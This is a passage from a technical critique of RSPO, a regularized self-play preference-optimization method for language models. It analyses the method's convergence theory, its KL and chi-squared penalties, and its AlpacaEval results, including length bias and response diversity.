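Chi-squared also fails, on responses that the policy makes less likely than μ does. Take two responses with μ = (0.5, 0.5), and compare the policies π = (0.01, 0.99) and π' = (0.02, 0.98). The condition multiplies the change in slope between the two policies by the change in probability and sums over responses. Chi-squared gives 0.0004, but the condition requires at least 0.0070, the value for entropy. A larger penalty cannot fix this in general, because entropy's curvature, 1/π, grows without limit as π approaches zero, while chi-squared's curvature, 1/μ, is fixed. Unlike chi-squared,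 forward KL satisfies a weaker version of the condition, in which entropy's curvature is multiplied by the smallest probability that μ gives any response. Sokota and colleagues note that their theorem adapts to such constants, but for text that probability is so small that the resulting guarantee has no practical value.

A chi-squared penalty can also violate the last condition. Suppose the population splits 51 to 49, as before, and μ outputs both responses equally often. The equilibrium then gives the minority's response zero probability whenever τ is 0.005 or less. With a reverse KL penalty, every response that μ can produce keeps some probability.

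The mixture of forward and reverse KL that Tang and colleagues use for Mistral satisfies the theorem's condition after rescaling. Its weights are 0.5 for reverse KL and 0.1 for forward KL, which is the same as 0.5 times (reverse KL + 0.2 forward KL). Forward KL's curvature is never negative, so the expression in parentheses curves at least as strongly as reverse KL alone. RSPO has no useful proof of convergence with forward KL or chi-squared alone, but the theorem gives only a sufficient condition, so training with either penalty may still converge.

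### The theorem and the training runs

Even for reverse KL, the theorem is a long way from the training that Tang and colleagues carried out. The first discrepancy is in the algebra. Their version of the mirror descent update contains the penalty τR where Sokota and colleagues have ητR. Without the factor η, the method solves a game whose penalty is weaker by that factor. The sum of two squares above gives the same answer, τ = λ/η. (For the other penalties, whose gradients are not doubled, it is half of that.)

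The paper gives no value for η, but Tang and colleagues stress that adding the penalty requires no change to an existing method's hyperparameters, so they probably kept SPPO's η = 1000. With λ = 0.5, the strength of the penalty in the game is then 0.0005. At that strength, the equilibrium policy for the 51-to-49 population outputs the minority's response about twice in a billion draws, compared with 47.5% of the time when τ = 0.1. The penalty is also small in the gradient of the loss. At the start of a round, a response with a win rate of 0.9 contributes 2 × 1000 × 0.4 = 800 to the gradient. If the policy already makes that response a million times more likely than μ does, the penalty contributes about 14 in the opposite direction. A penalty of that size matters mainly for responses whose win rates are very close to one half.

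The learning rate is the bigger problem. With τ = 0.0005, the theorem allows η up to 0.002, and η = 1000 is half a million times that. Lowering η to 0.002 would not help, because the bound would then take about 2.3 million rounds to shrink tenfold, and RSPO trains for three. Above the limit, the policy can cycle even though the penalty is applied in every round. In the equal-groups cycle, exact magnetic updates with η = 1000 and λ = 0.5 produce a policy that almost always outputs y2 after the first round, y3 after the second and third, and y1 after the fourth.

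Language model training does not make exact updates, however, and the proof that connects RSPO to mirror descent assumes on-policy training. Tang and colleagues say that they perform a single optimizer update on the batch they collect in each iteration, which makes training "effectively on-policy". If that is right, η no longer sets the step size, because the log(π/πₜ) term has no effect on the first update after sampling. The optimizer's learning rate determines how far the policy moves, and η only sets the balance between winning and staying near μ. But they also say that they follow SPPO and use a third of about 60,000 prompts in each of three iterations, which is hard to reconcile with a single update per iteration. With SPPO's batch size of 64, each iteration would have about 300 updates, all but the first on responses from a policy that training has already changed. A single update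 per iteration would also mean only three updates in total, which is very few for the changes in behavior that they report.

One part of the guarantee holds on either reading. If a round starts at the regularized equilibrium, the expected gradient of the loss is zero, so training has no tendency to move the policy away. This is true for any η, for any number of updates per round, and even with the constant 1/2 in place of the normalizer, though it can fail for penalties that require clipping. RSPO therefore has the intended fixed point, a policy that balances win rate against distance from μ with strength λ/η. The theorem does not establish that training reaches this policy or gets closer to it with each round.

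### Resetting the magnet

The theorem shows convergence to a regularized equilibrium, which is a compromise between people's preferences and μ. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, argue that this compromise fails to reflect what people really want, and they seek last-iterate convergence to the equilibrium of the original game instead. Their method solves a regularized game, makes the solution the new reference policy, and repeats. They prove that each solution is closer in KL divergence to the set of original equilibria than the one before, until the sequence converges. Any algorithm with last-iterate convergence, including Nash-MD, can solve the individual regularized games.

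For the 51-to-49 population with τ = 0.1, each game adds 0.1 to the log-odds of y1. The policy outputs y1 52.5% of the time after the first game, 73% after ten and 99.3% after fifty. As the games continue, the probability that it outputs y2 approaches zero.

Tang and colleagues object that resetting the reference policy removes the lasting pull toward the original μ, so the method effectively reverts to multiplicative weights with several updates in each round. If the preference model's probabilities are accurate everywhere, the pull toward μ only distorts the result, and Wang and colleagues have the better target. That seems unlikely for a model as small as PairRM, and keeping μ fixed offers some protection against its errors that resetting it loses. The dispute matters less for RSPO's actual settings than for its theory, because at τ = 0.0005 the two equilibria can be almost the same.

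### Convergence for neural networks

The proofs so far assume that training can adjust the probability of each response separately. In a neural network, changing one parameter changes the probabilities of many responses at once. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this case for plain self-play with gradient steps and a reverse KL penalty, and shows that this method is equivalent to running IPO on freshly sampled responses. RSPO with reverse KL reduces to the same method if each batch gets exactly one gradient step, so the paper's theorem is the closest available guarantee for RSPO in practice.

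Their result requires τm ≥ G², where τ is the strength of the penalty, G bounds how fast the policy's probabilities change as the parameters change, and m is a lower bound on how steep the objective is when the policy is far from its best response. Under this condition and some regularity assumptions, exact gradients shrink the gap to the regularized equilibrium geometrically, down to an error that depends on how well the network can represent the policies it needs. With sampled responses, the proof also needs batches that grow during training. The condition arises because every gradient step changes the opponent as well as the player, which changes the best response. A larger τ limits that change. Tiapkin and colleagues warn that training may be unstable when the condition fails. A τ of 0.0005 makes the condition hard to meet.

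They remove the condition by adding a second anchor. An outer loop fixes a recent version of the policy, and an inner loop trains with penalties for moving away from both that version and μ. The recent version stabilizes training, while μ still determines the equilibrium. The practical variant, Nash Prox, uses a moving average of the model's past parameters as the second anchor. This average trails the current model and needs no separate outer loop. RSPO's log(π/πₜ) term has a similar purpose, but its anchor πₜ is reset to the newest policy at the start of every round.

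## What the experiments show about quality, length and diversity

The convergence theorem does not cover the training Tang and colleagues ran, so the evidence for RSPO is mostly the performance of the trained models. They fine-tuned three small models from 2023 and 2024: Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-IT, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters. PairRM compared responses during training, and GPT-4-class models judged the trained models, mainly on AlpacaEval 2.0. No human raters took part. On AlpacaEval, RSPO beats SPPO by about seven points for Mistral and five for LLaMA, and the two methods score about the same for Gemma.

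### How the length-controlled win rate works

RSPO often makes responses longer, so the correction for the judges' bias toward length matters a good deal. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fit a logistic regression for each model that predicts the judge's choices:

log-odds of beating the baseline = model term + instruction term + length term.

The length term depends on how much longer the model's response is than the baseline's. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, setting this difference to zero gives the predicted preference between two responses of equal length. The length-controlled win rate is the average of these predictions over all instructions. For example, if the first two terms add up to −0.6 and the length term is 0.12, the predicted win rate is 38% with the length term and 35% without it.

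Correcting for response length can change a ranking. RSPO's best Mistral policy has a raw win rate of 38.3%, compared with 29.1% for Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's strongest model of early 2024. With length control, Claude's win rate is higher, at 40.5% compared with 35.4%. Dubois and colleagues found that length control raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Chatbot Arena is a site where people vote on pairs of anonymous responses.

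The estimate for a single model can still be wrong. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression needs both long and short responses from a model. If a model's responses are always longer than the baseline's, there is no evidence of how it would do at equal length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) shows how large the errors can be by comparing length-controlled estimates with human judgments for three kinds of GPT-4 responses. When the competing responses were of similar length, people preferred the concise responses 29.6% of the time, the detailed ones 56.0%, and those written for high quality 58.9%. The length-controlled estimates were 35.2%, 54.1% and 49.4%. The 9.5-point error for the high-quality responses is larger than any gain RSPO achieves over SPPO. Such errors probably partly cancel when the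 two policies come from the same base model and have similar lengths, as with Mistral.

### Nine rounds without a penalty

To see what happens when self-play continues, Tang and colleagues reran SPPO on Mistral for nine rounds instead of three.

| Round | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.36% | 24.04% | 1,802 |
| 3 | 29.17% | 29.75% | 2,051 |
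| 6 | 28.03% | 30.99% | 2,435 |
| 8 | 22.94% | 28.26% | 2,691 |
| 9 | 24.47% | 28.57% | 3,402 |

The length-controlled win rate peaks in round 3. The raw win rate keeps rising until round 6, which suggests that the later gains came from longer responses. After that, both rates fall while the responses keep getting longer.

Tang and colleagues attribute the decline to over-optimization. This is plausible because PairRM favors long responses, but the rerun does not establish it. It would help to know whether PairRM's scores kept rising as the judge's fell. With only three subsets of prompts for nine rounds, the later rounds presumably reused prompts, which could also have hurt performance.

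They illustrate the problem with a small game in which one player picks x to minimize and the other picks y to maximize

(α/2)x² + (x − 1)(y − 1) − (α/2)y².

The true preferences have α = 2, which puts the equilibrium at x = 0.6 and y = −0.2. The preference model has α = 1, which puts its equilibrium at x = 1 and y = 0. Without a penalty, training moves toward the model's equilibrium, while a well-tuned penalty can keep the players near the true one. But Tang and colleagues placed the reference point on the opposite side of the true equilibrium from the model's, so pulling the players toward the reference point was bound to help. With a reference point elsewhere, the penalty could pull the players away from both equilibria.

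The RSPO paper reports that reverse KL mitigates the decline in language models. Its tables of RSPO results stop at round 3, when SPPO performs best, so the comparisons below do not give RSPO an unfair advantage by using a degraded SPPO as the baseline.

### Results for three base models

| Base model | SPPO, round 3 | Length | RSPO, round 3 | Length | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 28.53% | 2,163 | 35.44% | 2,286 | forward and reverse KL |
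| LLaMA | 38.77% | 2,066 | 43.66% | 2,504 | reverse KL, λ = 0.5 |
| Gemma | 50.54% | 2,471 | 51.83% | 2,443 | reverse KL, λ = 0.1 |

The percentages are length-controlled win rates. Each is based on 805 instructions, so its standard error is at most about 1.8 points. Gemma's gain of 1.3 points could easily be due to chance, although Tang and colleagues describe the improvement in quality as consistent. LLaMA's gain is larger, but its responses also became 21% longer, so that result depends more on the length correction.

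Nearly all of RSPO's advantage over SPPO appears in the third round. RSPO is behind on all three base models after the first round. After the second, it leads by about a point on Mistral and LLaMA and trails slightly on Gemma. In the third round, its score on Mistral rises from 27.91% to 35.44%. A penalty that slows the policy at first and helps later would produce this pattern, but more rounds would be needed to know whether the gain lasts.

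The way Tang and colleagues chose settings probably inflates RSPO's gains. They tuned the penalty and λ for each base model but used SPPO's default settings. For Mistral, they compared values of λ on AlpacaEval itself, and another version of the paper mentions more than 120 fine-tuned Mistral models. Picking the best of many models on the benchmark that also measures the gain favors models that scored well by chance. If twenty equally good models had independent errors of 1.7 points, the best would score about three points above their average.

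A more cautious estimate for Mistral averages all three reported settings that include reverse KL with λ = 0.5. Reverse KL alone scored 34.21%, and adding forward KL gave 32.24% with a weight of 0.01 and 35.44% with a weight of 0.1. The average is 34.0%, still a substantial gain of about five points over the average of the original SPPO run and the rerun.

RSPO also does better on most other tests, but by smaller margins. In the first version of the paper, Tang and colleagues report that RSPO on Mistral scored 22.9 on Arena-Hard, against 19.2 for SPPO, and 7.75 on MT-Bench, against 7.59. The Arena-Hard difference is less than twice its standard error. On ArmoRM, a reward model that scores several aspects of a response separately, RSPO scored 0.719 overall and SPPO 0.716. RSPO did slightly better on instruction following and truthfulness and slightly worse on honesty and helpfulness.

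### Where the gain comes from

Both methods train on PairRM's preferences, and on held-out prompts PairRM preferred RSPO's Mistral responses to SPPO's 57% of the time. This is surprising because SPPO optimizes only for winning PairRM's comparisons, while RSPO also penalizes distance from μ. If SPPO had reached the equilibrium of PairRM's game, no policy could beat it more than half the time. So SPPO was not at the equilibrium after three rounds, and the penalty appears to help training find responses that PairRM prefers, in addition to any protection it gives against PairRM's mistakes. Some of the 57% may come from length, since RSPO's responses are a little longer.

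This is the closest the language-model experiments come to measuring distance from an equilibrium. Tang and colleagues do not estimate how far RSPO's policy is from the regularized equilibrium, so the experiments do not test the convergence theorem directly.

The penalty probably also helps by protecting the policy from the preference model's mistakes. Tang and colleagues also trained LLaMA against GPM-8B, an 8-billion-parameter preference model. SPPO with GPM-8B performed about as well as RSPO with PairRM, and RSPO's improvement with the larger model was only 0.44 points. They present this as an efficiency gain, since the policy and PairRM together have 47% fewer parameters than the policy and GPM-8B. The gain applies only to training, because users never run the preference model. The result also suggests that the penalty helps less when the preference model is better.

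The self-play game itself may contribute little. SimPO, which trains on fixed pairs of responses and uses neither self-play nor a reference policy, scored 32.1% on Mistral, above SPPO and three points below RSPO. PairRM rated RSPO and SimPO even, at 50%. Tang and colleagues did not combine the same penalties with an ordinary reward model or test on preferences known to be cyclic. Their results support adding a penalty to self-play but don't show whether a game is better than a reward model with the same penalty.

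### How each penalty affects length

The LLaMA runs show the effects of the two KL penalties most clearly.

| Penalty on LLaMA | Length-controlled win rate, round 3 | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| None (SPPO) | 38.77% | 2,066 |
| Forward KL, λ = 0.01 | 36.80% | 1,998 |
| Forward KL, λ = 0.1 | 36.64% | 1,948 |
| Reverse KL, λ = 0.5 | 43.66% | 2,504 |
| Forward and reverse KL | 41.84% | 2,465 |

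Reverse KL adds 438 characters to the average response. On Mistral, Tang and colleagues found that responses get longer as λ rises, for both reverse KL and chi-squared. This is odd because both penalties pull the policy toward μ, the original Mistral model, whose responses average only 1,676 characters, so a stronger pull should make responses shorter. One possible reason is PairRM's bias toward long responses. If reverse KL helps the policy win PairRM's comparisons, it may also help the policy exploit that bias.

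Forward KL has the opposite effect, but a much smaller one. With λ = 0.1, it shortens LLaMA's responses by 118 characters. On Mistral, in combination with reverse KL, raising its weight from 0.01 to 0.1 reduces the average length from 2,411 to 2,286 characters. Differences of this size can arise even when the method stays the same. After three rounds, the rerun of SPPO gave responses 112 characters shorter than the original run by Wu and colleagues. A series of Mistral runs gives better evidence that forward KL shortens responses, because both length and raw win rate fell as its weight rose.

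Tang and colleagues attribute the shorter responses to forward KL's mass-averaging. In their account, a policy has to keep some probability on everything μ might output, which would include short responses. The LLaMA results count against a simpler explanation, that PairRM pushes length up and forward KL just slows training down. The policy trained with λ = 0.1 writes responses about as long as those from SPPO's policy after one round (1,948 characters against 1,962), yet it scores 36.64% against 31.73%, and slower training alone would not explain that improvement.

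The way Tang and colleagues estimate forward KL offers another explanation. Their importance-sampled version raises the probability of each sampled response y in proportion to the ratio μ(y)/π(y), which is capped at 10. This ratio is a product over the tokens in the response, so it tends to shrink as responses get longer. If the policy makes each token of its own responses 2% more likely than μ does, the ratio is about 0.14 for a response of 100 tokens and 0.00005 for one of 500. The estimator would then raise the probability of the short response and hardly affect the long one.

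An exact calculation would offset this by giving very large weights to responses that μ favors and the policy now rarely produces. With five samples and clipping, those responses have little effect, so the shortening may come more from the estimator than from forward KL itself. Sampling directly from μ would be a better test, but the runs that compared different regularization weights used importance sampling.

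Forward KL's effect on quality is less clear than its effect on raw win rates. It lowers the length-controlled win rate on LLaMA by about two points, but on Mistral, Tang and colleagues report a length-controlled rate of 30.09% with forward KL alone, slightly above SPPO's. They attribute the falling raw win rates to forward KL's failure to meet the theorem's curvature condition. Chi-squared also fails that condition, though they treat it as passing, and its length-controlled rate on Mistral is almost the same, at 29.97%. The condition is a weak explanation for either result because the actual training is so far from meeting the theorem's other requirements.

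Tang and colleagues combined reverse and forward KL on Mistral to get the higher win rate of reverse KL and the shorter responses of forward KL. The combination beat reverse KL alone by 1.2 points, but a run with a much smaller forward KL weight of 0.01 scored two points below reverse KL alone. A weight that small should change very little, which suggests that two runs can differ by a couple of points by chance. On LLaMA, the combination did worse than reverse KL alone. Reverse KL seems to provide nearly all of the improvement.

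### Diversity

To measure diversity, Tang and colleagues generated 16 responses to each AlpacaEval prompt with the Mistral policies and kept the first 200 tokens of each. They computed Self-BLEU, which measures how much each response shares short word sequences with the others, so a lower score means more varied wording.

| Penalty on Mistral | Self-BLEU, round 1 | Self-BLEU, round 3 |
|---|---|---|
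| None (SPPO) | 0.751 | 0.758 |
| Forward KL | 0.756 | 0.760 |
| Chi-squared | 0.745 | 0.739 |
| Forward and reverse KL | 0.747 | 0.714 |
| Reverse KL | 0.747 | 0.691 |

The forward KL scores appear in the first version of the paper but not in the conference version. Over the three rounds, responses become slightly more alike without a penalty and noticeably more varied with reverse KL, although reverse KL is often thought to reduce diversity.

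Tang and colleagues explain that μ probably has many peaks, because its original training data was diverse, and that a pull toward μ can bring some of them back. This fits the earlier point that reverse KL allows a policy to lose a peak but does not cause the loss. It is less clear why diversity should increase in every round, since the first round starts from μ. The paper reports no Self-BLEU score for μ, so readers cannot tell whether the final policy is more diverse than μ.

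The estimators may again partly explain these effects. A policy's own samples are, on average, more likely under the policy than under μ, so the reverse KL estimator tends to lower the probability of the sampled responses, which leaves more probability for other responses. Chi-squared also lowers the probability of the sampled responses, while importance-sampled forward KL raises it. An equal push on every response would cancel on average if training were fully on-policy, but not over hundreds of updates on the same batch. This would account for the direction of all three effects in the table, though nobody has tested it on these models.

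In a small simulation, responses are points in a plane, and many of them are equally good. SPPO converges to a single point, the kind of collapse that the penalty should prevent, while RSPO with forward KL toward a uniform reference policy covers several good regions. Forward KL did not have this benefit for Mistral, which Tang and colleagues attribute to clipping.

Self-BLEU also cannot distinguish different answers from the same answer in different words, so a policy could score well and still give every user the majority's preferred view. Testing whether RSPO preserves minority preferences, as the regularized equilibrium does in the 51-to-49 example, would require prompts on which people are known to disagree.
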